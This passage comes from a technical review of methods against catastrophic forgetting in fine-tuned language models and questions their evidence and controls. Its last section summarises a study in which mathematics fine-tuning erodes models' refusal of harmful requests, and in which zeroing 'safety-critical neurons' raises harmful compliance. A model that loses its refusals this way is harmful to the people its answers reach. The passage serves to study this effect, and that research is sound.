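The new data are also unusual because they consist entirely of questions the model originally got wrong. When Yang and colleagues merged the four tests and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B in the ordinary way, it learned 1,878 of 1,978 injection questions and forgot 2,949 of 3,215 mastered ones, or 91.7 percent. A model guessing among four or five options would have forgotten only 75 to 80 percent. The model may have learned to avoid its original first choice, which was wrong on every injection question but right on every mastered one. If this conjecture is right, the old and new data conflict more here than they would in most fine-tuning, where the model already gets many of the training examples right.

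### Counts and magnitudes

Yang and colleagues state that the parameters that drive forgetting typically make up 50 to 75 percent of the total. The values in their results table range from 47.1 to 76.0 percent, and most of those for the Qwen models are close to 50 percent.

One half is also what random signs would give. If the old and new gradients had nothing to do with each other, each product would be negative with probability one half. With 1.5 billion independent parameters, the share of negative products would almost always fall within 0.004 percentage points of 50, so even 49 percent would look like a strong effect. But the parameters of a network are far from independent. On a single token, the gradient for a weight is the activation that the weight receives times an error signal, the slope of the loss at the weight's output. The gradient product for one old token and one new token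 therefore splits into two factors, one for the input and one for the output. If the activations agree in sign on a share $p$ of the inputs and the error signals agree on a share $q$ of the outputs, the share of driving parameters in the matrix is

$$p\,(1-q) + (1-p)\,q.$$

A matrix with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has four million weights, but only 4,000 signs determine all their labels. Suppose that 90 percent of the activations agree in sign, as can happen when some coordinates have the same sign for almost any text. If 45 percent of the error signals agree, 54 percent of the weights are labeled as driving forgetting. A slight imbalance among 2,000 error signals is therefore enough to put most of the four million weights in one category. Real gradients average over many tokens and don't split this neatly, but the example shows why a share of 54 percent can't be treated as billions of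 independent pieces of evidence. A share of 76 percent requires much broader disagreement in sign and is harder to dismiss.

A count also gives a parameter with a tiny product the same weight as one with a huge product. Yang and colleagues also add up the magnitudes, which is more informative because the change in the old loss depends on the total. They report +692 for the resisting parameters and −1851 for the driving ones. The net is −1159, so to first order the resisting parameters cancelled about 37 percent of the damage that the driving parameters would otherwise have done. If the two groups were equal in size, the average driving product would be 2.7 times as large as the average resisting one, so a split near 50 percent is compatible with severe forgetting.

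The imbalance between the two sums is better evidence of conflict than the size of either one. Even two unrelated gradients would produce a large positive sum and a large negative one, nearly equal in size, and sampling noise adds to both. Lan and colleagues found that in ordinary training, too, nearly half the parameters can raise the loss at a given step while the total loss falls.

### Training only the resisting parameters

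The training rule adds a switch to the usual update:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\,\mathbf{1}[s_j \ge 0]\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

The switch $\mathbf{1}[s_j \ge 0]$ equals 1 for a resisting parameter and 0 for a driving one. Each update takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the new data.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the old data, at the same parameter values.
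3. Multiply the old gradient by the optimizer's proposed step, parameter by parameter.
4. Apply the step only where it would lower the old loss or leave it unchanged.

To first order, the old loss then changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \sum_{j:\,s_j \ge 0} s_j \le 0.$$

The rule removes every term that would raise the old loss, so the sum cannot increase. Yang and colleagues prove the same for other optimizers. They state that zero forgetting requires a small enough learning rate and a known mastered set.

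When the whole mastered set supplied the old gradients, the models forgot nothing. Yang and colleagues required the new rule to learn at least as many questions as ordinary fine-tuning, so it could not win by learning less. These are the counts for Qwen2.5 1.5B with plain gradient descent:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning: learned | Forgotten | Resisting parameters only: learned | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
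| MMLU | 168 | 188 | 168 | 0 |
| MedQA | 191 | 264 | 193 | 0 |
| ARC-C | 104 | 88 | 163 | 0 |
| CSQA | 86 | 163 | 147 | 0 |

Plain gradient descent left most of the injection questions unlearned, but the new rule also avoided forgetting when the model learned nearly all of them. With Adam, the same model learned 648 of the 678 MMLU injection questions under the new rule and forgot none, whereas ordinary fine-tuning with Adam learned 647 and forgot 203. On the merged test, the model learned 1,893 questions under the new rule and forgot none, whereas it forgot 2,949 under ordinary fine-tuning.

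None of the 3,215 answers flipped, which is a stronger result than the proof guarantees. The inequality covers only the average loss on the mastered set, which can fall even if some individual answers get worse and flip. The proof also assumes infinitesimal steps. The absence of flips means that the steps were small enough and the benefit was widely spread.

The rule also trains the model on the old questions, which helps explain the result. It moves a parameter only if the move is in the direction that lowers the loss on those questions, and the new data determine how far the parameter moves. The mastered questions are therefore effectively part of the training data, and a low error rate on them is partly training performance.

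### Old questions left out of the labelling

Yang and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, computing the labels from one half of the mastered set and measuring forgetting on the other. They also tried replay, a standard remedy that mixes old examples into the new training data, drawing those examples from the half used to compute the labels. The table shows how many new questions Qwen2.5 1.5B learned and what share of the held-out mastered questions it forgot.

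| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Replay | Resisting parameters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 178 learned, 26.0% forgotten | 157, 14.4% | 179, 10.9% |
| MedQA | 208 learned, 50.4% forgotten | 124, 20.4% | 243, 11.6% |
| ARC-C | 104 learned, 10.4% forgotten | 86, 3.0% | 116, 1.9% |
| CSQA | 86 learned, 22.8% forgotten | 70, 6.8% | 147, 4.4% |

On the held-out half, forgetting no longer disappears, but Yang and colleagues report that it falls by 59.1 to 81.7 percent. The MMLU counts, which drop from 110 forgotten questions to 46, give a reduction of 58 percent. The rule also beat replay on both measures in every test, although replay had access to the same set of old questions. These results are the best evidence in the preprint that the labels capture something general about an ability, because the guarantee does not cover the held-out half.

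But the two halves came from the same test, so their gradients should be similar. A hospital that computes its labels from anatomy questions has reason to expect some protection for other anatomy questions, and much less reason to expect it for French grammar. The second version of the preprint adds experiments with other prompts, other languages, images and open-ended questions, and reports that the method reduces forgetting in these too.

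Yang and colleagues also held back half of the injection set to see whether the model learned anything beyond the questions it trained on. On the untrained half, ordinary fine-tuning corrected between 7.3 and 17.9 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the test, and the new rule corrected between 9.5 and 17.9 percent. So protecting the old answers did not reduce the small improvement on new questions. Some of these corrections will again be due to luck.

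### Comparison with gradient projection

Other methods also compare old and new gradients, but they change the direction of the whole update without freezing any parameters. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, OGD. After the network has learned the old task, OGD stores the gradient of the network's score for the right answer on each of a sample of old examples. During training on the new task, it subtracts from every new gradient the part that lies along any of the stored ones. The remaining gradient is at right angles to all of them, so a small step leaves the old scores almost unchanged. A-GEM, an earlier method, uses the gradient of the old loss and changes the update only when the sum of the gradient products is negative.

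Farajtabar and colleagues prefer the gradient of the score to the gradient of the loss because the loss gradient is close to zero when the network already fits an old example well, and so carries little information about what to protect. Collaborative Parameter Learning could have the same weakness, since its labels depend on loss gradients. A question that the model answers with near certainty contributes almost nothing to those labels, at least until the loss on that question begins to rise.

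OGD relies on stored gradients that go out of date as the parameters move, and Farajtabar and colleagues found that OGD did worse with large learning rates. They tested it on small networks that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a new way for each of five tasks. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 79.5 percent with OGD, 85.5 percent with A-GEM and 60.6 percent with plain training. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), projection also leaves each new task fewer directions to learn in and prevents any further improvement on the old tasks.

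In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models trained with OGD and A-GEM also forgot almost nothing, but they learned less. On CSQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B learned 147 new questions with Collaborative Parameter Learning and 84 with projection. This 75 percent gain is well above the range of 20.2 to 48.2 percent given in the abstract of the paper's second version. According to the abstract, the method also uses about 3 gigabytes less peak memory per billion parameters and 16.5 percent less computing time.

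The gain in learning is surprising, because a single step suggests the opposite. Take three parameters with old gradients of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 and new gradients of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.6. The gradient products are +0.10, −0.12 and −0.06, so only the first parameter is resisting. To first order, one step of plain gradient descent, of A-GEM and of the resisting-only rule has these effects:

| Update | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
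|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | +0.08η | −0.49η |
| A-GEM | 0 | −0.475η |
| Resisting parameters only | −0.10η | −0.04η |

In this small example, A-GEM loses very little new learning, while the resisting-only rule loses most of it. The ordering holds in general because A-GEM picks the direction closest to the new gradient among all those that do not raise the old loss to first order. The masked gradient is also one of those directions, so it can never be closer. For the same learning rate and old gradient, a masked step of plain gradient descent therefore never lowers the new loss by more than an A-GEM step does.

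The advantage of the resisting-only rule must therefore build up over many steps, or come from the choice of learning rates. A likely source of this advantage is the fall in the old loss. A-GEM holds the old loss level only to first order, so any upward curvature causes forgetting. In the example, the resisting-only rule lowers the old loss by 0.10η at each step, which can offset some curvature and so allow larger steps, or more of them, before an old answer becomes wrong. OGD is also limited because it protects every stored direction separately, even where a change would have improved the old answers. The counts of learned questions fit this explanation but do not test it.

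### From preventing forgetting to causing it

Freezing the driving parameters prevents forgetting on the questions that supply the labels, but this does not establish that those parameters cause forgetting or that the labels correspond to anything lasting in the network. The result follows from arithmetic, since a sum cannot rise when every term that would raise it is removed. If the steps were small, the rule would pass the same test even if the old data were questions with randomly chosen answers. The experiment could still have failed because of curvature, so it is useful to know that it did not.

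Projection methods weaken the inference further, because OGD and A-GEM freeze no parameters and still forget almost nothing. One can therefore prevent forgetting without locating it in particular parameters. Freezing all the driving parameters is also unnecessary. The positive and negative products sum to +692 and −1851, so freezing enough driving parameters to remove 1,159 from the negative side would bring the first-order change to zero. If a few large products dominate, that could be a small fraction of the parameters. The 50 to 75 percent is the share of products with a negative sign, and the share one would have to freeze may be much smaller.

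Yang and colleagues find that the labels also change with the data and as training proceeds, so a parameter that drives forgetting at one update may resist it at a later one. The rule therefore repeats its test at each update, and a "frozen" parameter is frozen only for that update. A driving parameter is one whose next step would raise the particular old loss being measured, given the new data and optimizer in use. Some of the variation will also be sampling error, because a different batch of questions may reverse the sign that determines the label.

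A random control would help to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of training fewer parameters. It would freeze an equally large set of randomly chosen parameters and train until the model had learned as much. The appendices to the first version of the preprint contain no such control. The closest comparison is a run with LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. On MMLU, the model learned 168 questions with each method, but forgot 176 with LoRA and 188 with full fine-tuning. On MedQA, it forgot 286 with LoRA and 264 with full fine-tuning. Training fewer parameters therefore did not prevent forgetting in this setting, but LoRA cannot replace the random control because it adds new matrices and differs from a random mask in too many other ways.

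Random freezing can help a good deal in practice, although to first order it should not. If each parameter has an even chance of being trained, learning and forgetting both shrink by half on average, so their ratio stays the same. Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HFT*, froze a random half of the weight matrices in Llama 2 7B while they trained it to follow instructions. Its average score on three tests of factual knowledge was 22.9 before training, 14.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 18.1 after half fine-tuning, so random freezing avoided about 40 percent of the loss. Half fine-tuning also gave a slightly higher average than ordinary fine-tuning on six tests of general ability, at 42.9 against 41.0. The same effect could account for some of the improvement on Yang and colleagues' held-out questions.

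How one draws the random set also matters. Hui and colleagues trained a model on eight tasks in sequence and measured the average drop on earlier tasks. The drop was 10.2 percent with full fine-tuning, 9.2 percent when they froze matrices picked anywhere in the model, and 5.6 percent when they froze half the matrices of each kind in each layer. A fair control for Collaborative Parameter Learning would therefore need to match the number of frozen parameters within each matrix as well as in total.

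*Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares selecting parameters by gradient size with selecting them at random. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B with LoRA on five tasks in turn: code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing. LoRA adds the product of two matrices, $B$ and $A$, to each of the original weight matrices. Because $B$ starts at zero, every parameter in $A$ has a zero gradient at first, so selecting by gradient size takes parameters only from $B$, while a random selection from all of LoRA takes some from each. To make the comparison fair, they drew both selections from $B$. Each run trained 1,651,508 parameters, 10 percent of $B$, and the runs differed only in whether those parameters were chosen for having the largest gradients on a set of 64 examples or at random.

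Random selection led to less forgetting in all seven pairs of runs. By the end of the series, the loss on the earlier tasks had risen by an average of 0.294 with random selection and 0.449 with gradient selection. The medical task accounted for about 80 percent of the difference. Gradient selection had fitted each task better at first, so part of the extra forgetting may have come from learning more, but its final loss on the earlier tasks was also 0.08 higher on average. Sun and colleagues could measure accuracy for only two tasks, and that comparison was inconclusive.

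These results are not direct evidence against Yang and colleagues, because the selection methods differ. Sun and colleagues selected parameters by the size of the gradient on general-purpose instructions, ignored its sign and kept the selection fixed for the whole series. Collaborative Parameter Learning uses the sign, measures it against the old data and updates the selection during training. The results do show that a gradient-based selection can do worse than a random one, which no one would have noticed without the random runs. A second useful control would reverse the rule and train only the driving parameters. Based on the reported sums, the first-order rise in the old loss should then be 1,851 units per step, 60 percent more than the 1,159 for ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate. A similar increase on held-out questions would support the labels much more directly than zero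 forgetting on the questions that produced them.

Yang and colleagues made their claims more cautious in the second version of their paper. In the first, they call strongly negative gradient similarity "the fundamental cause of forgetting" and conclude that conflicting neurons "induce forgetting". In the abstract of the second, they write that updates to conflicting parameters "contribute to forgetting", and they qualify the range of 50 to 75 percent with "typically". They also promise "negligible forgetting" instead of "zero forgetting". They had already conceded in the first version that the full mastered set is seldom available in practice, and nobody could write it down for a general-purpose language model.

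## Scoring whole neurons by importance, size of change and shift in activity

Yang and colleagues label single parameters, and the labels can change at every update. To identify the neurons responsible for forgetting, researchers must either combine the scores of thousands of weights or score each neuron directly. Most who work with neurons score them directly. Their scores measure how much an ability depends on a neuron, how far its weights moved during fine-tuning, or how much its activity shifted. A neuron can rank high on one of these measures and low on the others.

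### From weights to neurons

Path scores add up, so a neuron's forgetting score is the sum of its weights' scores, and the scores of driving and resisting weights partly cancel. For example, if one neuron's driving weights add 0.030 nats to the old loss and its resisting weights subtract 0.029, its score is +0.001. If a second neuron's driving weights add 0.004 and its resisting weights subtract 0.001, its score is +0.003, so it raised the old loss three times as much as the first. Summing absolute values instead gives 0.059 for the first neuron and 0.005 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

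The signed sum suits someone who plans to restore whole neurons. If interactions are weak, restoring the first neuron recovers about 0.001 nats. Restoring only its driving weights could recover 0.030, so a neuron with a score near zero may still contain much of the damage. Pooling over examples raises the same problem. If a neuron's change harms anatomy questions and helps dosage questions, its score is low if the average over questions is taken before the absolute value, and high if the absolute value is taken first.

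Methods that score a neuron directly often start from its activation. Let $a$ be the activation on one token, and $w_k$ the outgoing weight that carries it to coordinate $k$ of the residual stream. The gradient for $w_k$ is $a$ times the slope of the loss at that coordinate, from which it follows that

$$a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}.$$

The left side is a first-order estimate of how much the neuron's activity adds to the loss, compared with an activation of zero. The right side sums gradient times weight over the outgoing weights, keeping the signs. A one-step forgetting score instead sums gradient times *change*, $\sum_k \delta_k\,\partial L/\partial w_k$, plus similar terms for the incoming weights. It therefore estimates the effect of the weight changes made in fine-tuning, while importance estimates the effect of setting the neuron's activation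 to zero.

### Neurons that a task depends on

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, looked for neurons that matter to one task more than to others. They score neuron $j$ in layer $i$ as

$$R_j^i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega_j^i}\,\omega_j^i\right|,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the task's examples and $\omega_j^i$ is the neuron's output. This is the left side of the previous equation with the absolute value taken last, after the contributions of the individual weights have cancelled. The estimate assumes that neurons act independently, and it ignores curvature. Leng and Xiong defend the second step on the ground that the higher derivatives of the activation function are close to zero, but the loss depends on a neuron through every later layer too, and those layers add curvature of their own. Their "neurons" are columns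 of either MLP matrix, so they include output coordinates of the MLP as well as hidden neurons in the strict sense.

The 10 percent of neurons with the highest scores count as specific to the task. Leng and Xiong tested them on six classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and six generation tasks, such as summarizing news. In one test they took a model already fine-tuned on many tasks and set the chosen neurons to zero. In the other they started from the original model and trained only those neurons. These are the average results for Llama 2 7B, as accuracy for classification and as ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with a reference text) for generation:

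| | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, all neurons active | 87.7 | 45.6 |
| Random tenth set to zero | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| Task-specific tenth set to zero | 76.0 | 32.0 |
| Original model | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Random tenth trained | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| Task-specific tenth trained | 83.2 | 37.0 |

Another model, Bloom 7B1, showed a similar pattern. Silencing one task's neurons also harmed that task more than it harmed the others, which is better evidence of specificity than the comparison with random neurons. That comparison is weaker because the score includes the neuron's output as a factor, so it favors neurons with large outputs, and setting those to zero disturbs the network more than silencing an average neuron does. A stricter control would use random neurons with similarly large outputs.

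The training results are harder to interpret because choosing the right neurons raised accuracy by almost 29 points in the first experiment but only about two in a later one. In the later experiment, Leng and Xiong trained a tenth of the neurons on three classification tasks, tested the model on three others, and varied how many of the trained neurons were specific to the tested tasks. Average accuracy was 82.2 when all of them were, and 80.2 when 10 percent were and the rest were drawn at random from the other neurons. In the first experiment, a random tenth reached only 54.3 on the same three tests. A largely random choice should not do so much better in the later experiment, where the model did not train on the tested tasks. The experiments may have differed in some other respect, or the random runs in the first may have trained poorly.

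To reduce forgetting, Leng and Xiong trained a model on several tasks in turn, updating only the current task's neurons. After four text-classification tasks, average accuracy across them was 71.3 percent, compared with 47.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. After eight tasks, it was 70.0 percent, compared with 34.6 percent. A variant that weights each task's neurons at inference by similarity between tasks reached 73.3 percent after four tasks and 72.0 percent after eight. O-LoRA, which does not score neurons but restricts each task's changes to directions orthogonal to the earlier ones, reached 76.1 and 71.6 percent.

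The comparison doesn't include a run that updates a random tenth of the neurons for each task, which matters because Hui and colleagues reduced forgetting by freezing random matrices. The method also doesn't protect neurons that earlier tasks share with the new task. For two groups of three classification tasks, 20.8 percent of the neurons specific to either group were specific to both.

### Training the units that matter least

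The reverse strategy puts new knowledge into the units that the old abilities depend on least. In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues apply it to the last matrix of each MLP. They score each row of that matrix, which they call a knowledge vector. A row holds all the weights that feed one output coordinate, one from each hidden neuron in the layer, so it is not a neuron in the strict sense.

The score is a form of integrated gradients. Let $z_{l,j}$ be output coordinate $j$ of the MLP in layer $l$, and let $s$ be the raw score that the model gives to the target token. Then

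$$\text{Attr}_{l,j} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(\alpha z_{l,j})}{\partial z_{l,j}}\,d\alpha,$$

which Wang and colleagues approximate with seven steps between zero and the actual value. Integrated gradients normally also multiplies this average slope by $z_{l,j}$. The formula in the paper omits that factor, so it measures how sensitive the answer is to the coordinate and leaves out how large the coordinate was.

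They compute the scores on MMLU questions. For each question, they mark the lowest-scoring rows in every layer, up to a fixed percentage. They then train the rows marked most often and freeze the rest of the model. The rows selected with a reduced sample of MMLU questions overlapped 97.57 percent with those selected with the full test.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to call software functions and then measured the average relative drop on six general tests. The drop was 1.23 percent when they trained 30 percent of the rows with LoKI, 4.92 percent with DoRA (a refinement of LoRA) and 16.11 percent with LoRA itself. The three models were almost equally good at calling functions, with accuracies of 58.93, 58.90 and 58.32 percent. On a second task, ranking search results, full fine-tuning reduced the general performance of Qwen2.5 0.5B by 84.13 percent, while LoKI reduced it by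 0.46 to 8.86 percent. The smallest loss came from training the most rows, but those runs also used a lower learning rate.

Two further experiments test the scores more directly. Setting the 1 percent of rows with the highest scores to zero in Llama 3.1 8B lowered general performance by 36.73 percent, while zeroing the lowest 1 percent lowered it by 11.35 percent. The scores therefore carry some information about which rows matter for general performance, but 11 percent is a large loss for rows that are supposed to be spare. Without results for a random 1 percent, one can't tell whether the lowest-scoring rows matter less than average.

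The other experiment varied which tenth of the rows in Qwen2.5 0.5B received the training on search results:

| Rows trained | Average drop on general tests |
|---|---|
| Lowest scores, equal number in every layer | 8.86% |
| Lowest scores in the model as a whole | 30.48% |
| Highest scores in the model as a whole | 39.04% |

Training the least important rows instead of the most important reduced forgetting by less than 9 points, and spreading the least important rows evenly across layers reduced it by almost 22 more. Wang and colleagues found that the highest and lowest scores cluster in the same layers, so selecting rows globally by either extreme concentrates training in a few layers. Hui and colleagues also got less forgetting from random freezing when they balanced it across layers. LoKI's success may owe more to balance than to importance. The missing test is to train the same number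 of randomly chosen rows in each layer.

### Relevance for single weights

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, score individual weights and protect each one in proportion to its importance. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the raw score of the predicted token and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step among the quantities that produced it. Suppose an output $c$ is the sum of products $a_i w_i$, where $a_i$ is an input and $w_i$ its weight, and that $c$ has received relevance $R$. Each product gets a share of $R$ equal to its share of $c$, and half of that goes to the weight:

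$$R(w_i) = \frac12\,\frac{a_i w_i}{c}\,R.$$

If the products are 6 and −2, so $c = 4$, and $R$ is also 4, the two weights receive 3 and −1, and so do the two inputs. These four shares add up to $R$, so no relevance is lost. The shares become erratic when large products nearly cancel. With products of 6 and −5.9, $c$ is only 0.1, and the weights receive 30 and −29.5 times $R$.

Liu and colleagues train a separate model on each task and compute relevance on the examples it answers correctly. For each weight, they rescale the scores so that no magnitude exceeds 1, then average the highest scores over examples. When the main model later learns a new task, they take each weight's highest score on any earlier task, replace negative values with zero, and multiply the weight's gradient by one minus the result. A weight with a score of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its gradient.

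How much protection this gives depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, reducing the gradient to a tenth also reduces the step to a tenth. Under Adam, the same reduction has almost no effect on the step, because the average gradient $\hat m_i$ and the square root of $\hat v_i$ both shrink to a tenth and their ratio stays the same. So under Adam, only weights with a score of almost exactly 1 would stay in place.

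After Llama 3.2 3B had learned ten sets of concepts in sequence, its average score was 16.35 with this method and 13.75 with ordinary sequential training. On seven more varied tasks, the averages were 41.99 and 36.45. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, averaged 7.92 with the method and 7.57 with replay. Liu and colleagues say the method gave GPT-2 the best score on nine of the ten sets, but their table shows it best on five and tied on a sixth. With elastic weight consolidation, GPT-2 averaged 0.10 and scored almost zero even on the last set it was trained on. The penalty seems to have prevented learning altogether, so that comparison indicates little about the two ways of measuring importance.

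Liu and colleagues also compared the weights most important for summarizing meetings with those most important for completing code. The two lists overlapped little when separate models had learned the tasks, and more when one model had learned them one after the other. The researchers infer that learning the second task tends to change weights that the first one needs. Part of the increase may be an artifact, because both lists then come from a single model, where a weight's scores for the two tasks are both proportional to its value.

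The importance scores from all three methods can rank units by risk but can't show where damage occurred. LoKI's scores would be the same whether the model was later fine-tuned on drug facts or French poetry, although the forgetting would differ. A ranking by risk may be enough for someone who only wants to prevent forgetting.

### Large changes as signs of a new skill

The weights before and after fine-tuning are enough to compute how far each neuron moved, which requires no gradients and no old data. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, used this to repair language models that had learned to answer questions about images and had become worse at text. Their method, Neuron-Fusion, scores neuron $i$ as

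$$C(i) = \sum_j |\Delta_{i,j}|,$$

where $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the change in its weight $j$. Absolute values rule out cancellation, so a neuron scores high if its weights moved, whichever way they went. Yu and Ananiadou found that a small number of neurons moved much further than the rest. They hypothesize that these carry the new visual skill, and that small changes spread over many neurons cause the forgetting.

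Neuron-Fusion therefore weakens the changes in general, either by scaling them all down or by keeping only some of them. Then it restores the neurons that moved furthest to their full fine-tuned values, or enlarges their surviving changes until each neuron's total is what it was. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over seven language tests and six vision tests:

| | Language | Vision | Mean of both |
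|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as it was before visual training | 62.91 | 48.63 | 55.77 |
| After visual training | 57.14 | 64.76 | 60.95 |
| All changes scaled down equally | 61.39 | 63.90 | 62.65 |
| Best version of Neuron-Fusion | 61.89 | 63.90 | 62.90 |

Scaling every change by the same factor, without singling out any neurons, recovered 74 percent of the lost language performance and lowered vision performance by less than one point. Selecting neurons raised the mean by another 0.25 points. On Mistral 7B, it scored 0.19 points higher than the best existing method. Gains this small only weakly support the idea that the neurons that change most have a special role.

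The intermediate stages are more informative. With only a fifth of the weight changes kept, the model answered 7 percent of questions correctly on ScienceQA, a test that includes questions about pictures. Restoring the influence of the neurons that had changed most raised this to 52.6 percent. Most of the improvement came on questions where the model had previously given an answer that wasn't one of the options. So the neurons with large changes contribute to the visual skill, but by definition they also contain more of the total change than other neurons. Restoring an equal amount of change in randomly chosen neurons would show whether the location of the change matters.

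The evidence is weaker for the other half of the hypothesis, that the small changes cause the forgetting. Language performance fell gradually as Yu and Ananiadou restored more neurons, as one would expect if the large changes also caused some of the forgetting.

### Large changes as signs of damage

Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, argue that a change does more harm if it is large relative to the weight's original value. They also undo part of the fine-tuning after it has finished, but choose individual weights. If $W$ is a weight's original value, $\Delta W$ its change and $\overline{|W|}$ the average size of the original weights in the same matrix, the score is

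$$S = |\Delta W| - \overline{|W|}\,\frac{|\Delta W|}{|W|}.$$

The first term favors large changes, which Huang and colleagues associate with the new task, and the second penalizes large relative changes, which they associate with forgetting. They keep the 10 percent of changes that score highest and reset the other weights to their old values.

Factoring out $|\Delta W|$ makes the rule easier to interpret:

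$$S = |\Delta W|\left(1 - \frac{\overline{|W|}}{|W|}\right).$$

The bracket is positive only for weights that started larger than average. If the average size is 0.02, a change of 0.001 scores +0.0005 on a weight of 0.04 and −0.001 on a weight of 0.01. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, about 42 percent of them are larger than average, more than enough to fill the 10 percent. The method therefore undoes all changes to weights of below-average size and keeps the largest changes among the others, with some preference for bigger weights.

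Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on eight datasets and measured general ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. After training on one of them, a small set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the model's general average fell from 0.620 to 0.140. Using this rule to prune, or undo, 90 percent of the changes brought the average back to 0.624 and raised accuracy on the new task from 0.890 to 0.897. Averaged over all eight datasets, the pruned models scored 0.611 on general ability, against 0.613 for the original model, and 0.814 on the new tasks, against 0.816 without pruning. Training on the sentence task with LoRA also kept the general average at 0.620 without ranking any weights, but accuracy on that task was lower, at 0.866.

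A simpler rule that keeps the largest 10 percent of changes, whatever the original weight, gave a general average of only 0.465 after the sentence task. Both rules keep the same number of changes, so the choice of weights matters. But the simpler rule also keeps the largest possible total change, which may cause some of the extra forgetting.

One of their experiments could separate the two explanations. It keeps the changes with the largest ratio $|\Delta W|/|W|$, which move the weights less in total than the largest changes do. If the ratio didn't matter, the model should forget less, but it forgot more. With half the changes kept after training on Winogrande (a test of common sense), the general average was 0.355 for the largest ratios and 0.577 for the largest changes. This would be good evidence that the ratio matters if the paper's numbers were reliable, but two of its tables are inconsistent.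 For the rule that keeps the largest 10 percent of changes after training on another dataset, WikiQA, one table gives a general average of 0.621 and the other gives 0.129.

The two methods can disagree about the same weight. For example, fine-tuning might move a weight from 0.01 to 0.03 in a matrix where the average size is 0.02. In Neuron-Fusion, this large change raises the neuron's score and makes the method more likely to keep it as part of the new skill. In forgetting-aware pruning, the weight scores −0.02 and returns to its old value. Both methods work reasonably well because both undo a large part of the fine-tuning, so their success doesn't show which interpretation of a large change is right. Neither formula includes the loss on the old data, so neither can distinguish a change that improved the old answers from one that made them worse.

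### Shifts in activity

Fine-tuning can change a neuron's activity without changing the neuron's own weights, by altering the layers that feed it. Measuring activity therefore shows where the effects of fine-tuning appear, which may be far from the weights that caused them.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, used such a measure to study a case of forgetting in which models trained on mathematics comply more often with harmful requests. They measure the loss of refusal by the rise in the misalignment rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned eight models with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and tested them on 300 requests. The misalignment rate rose by an average of 5.27 percentage points. As a control, they kept the stories from the problems but replaced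 each mathematical question with one whose answer the model could copy from the text. The average change was then −0.05 points.

Individual models differed widely from that average. Mistral 7B rose by 7.16 points on the copying task and 11.28 on the mathematics, while Mixtral, a larger related model, rose by 13.31 and 16.64. In both models, most of the loss of refusal occurred without any training on reasoning.

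To find the neurons behind refusal, Yan and colleagues pair each harmful request with a copy that adds an explicit statement of criminal intent, which makes models much more likely to refuse. For each pair, they list the MLP coordinates whose activation the added statement raises most, then keep the coordinates that appear on every list. They call these safety-critical neurons, although the description suggests they are output coordinates, as in LoKI. Since the paired requests also differ in wording, some of the coordinates may respond to talk of crime whether or not the model refuses.

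Setting the safety-critical neurons to zero raised the misalignment rate by 13.26 points on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.19 points when the safety-critical neurons were zeroed and by 7.32 when the random ones were. Yan and colleagues conclude that safety and mathematical reasoning depend on the same neurons. But the selection may just favor neurons with large activations, which many abilities need, and the comparison with random neurons doesn't control for that.

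Their forgetting measure, the reciprocal activation shift, combines two quantities. One is how much activations shrink on harmful requests, and the other is how much they grow on mathematics problems. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ before fine-tuning and $a'_j$ its activation afterwards, the two are

$$\delta^-_{\text{safe}} = \frac1n \sum_{j:\,a_j > a'_j} \left|\frac{a_j - a'_j}{a'_j}\,a_j\right|, \qquad \delta^+_{\text{math}} = \frac1n \sum_{j:\,a'_j > a_j} \left|\frac{a'_j - a_j}{a_j}\,a'_j\right|,$$

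with activations on harmful requests in the first and on mathematics in the second, and $n$ the number of neurons. The measure is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta^-_{\text{safe}}\,\delta^+_{\text{math}}}{\delta^-_{\text{safe}} + \delta^+_{\text{math}}}.$$

A harmonic mean is high only if both quantities are high. Shifts of 4 and 1 give 1.6, whereas shifts of 2.5 and 2.5 give 2.5. The idea is that if the two tasks compete for the same neurons, a loss of activity on one should go together with a gain on the other.

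The division makes the measure unstable near zero. An activation that falls from 1 to 0.5 contributes 1 to the first sum, one that falls to 0.01 contributes 99, and one that falls to −1 contributes only 2. A few neurons whose activations end up near zero can therefore dominate the total.

Yan and colleagues saved eight checkpoints while training each of four models on GSM8K and correlated several measures with the rise in misalignment. The KL divergence in the last row measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's.

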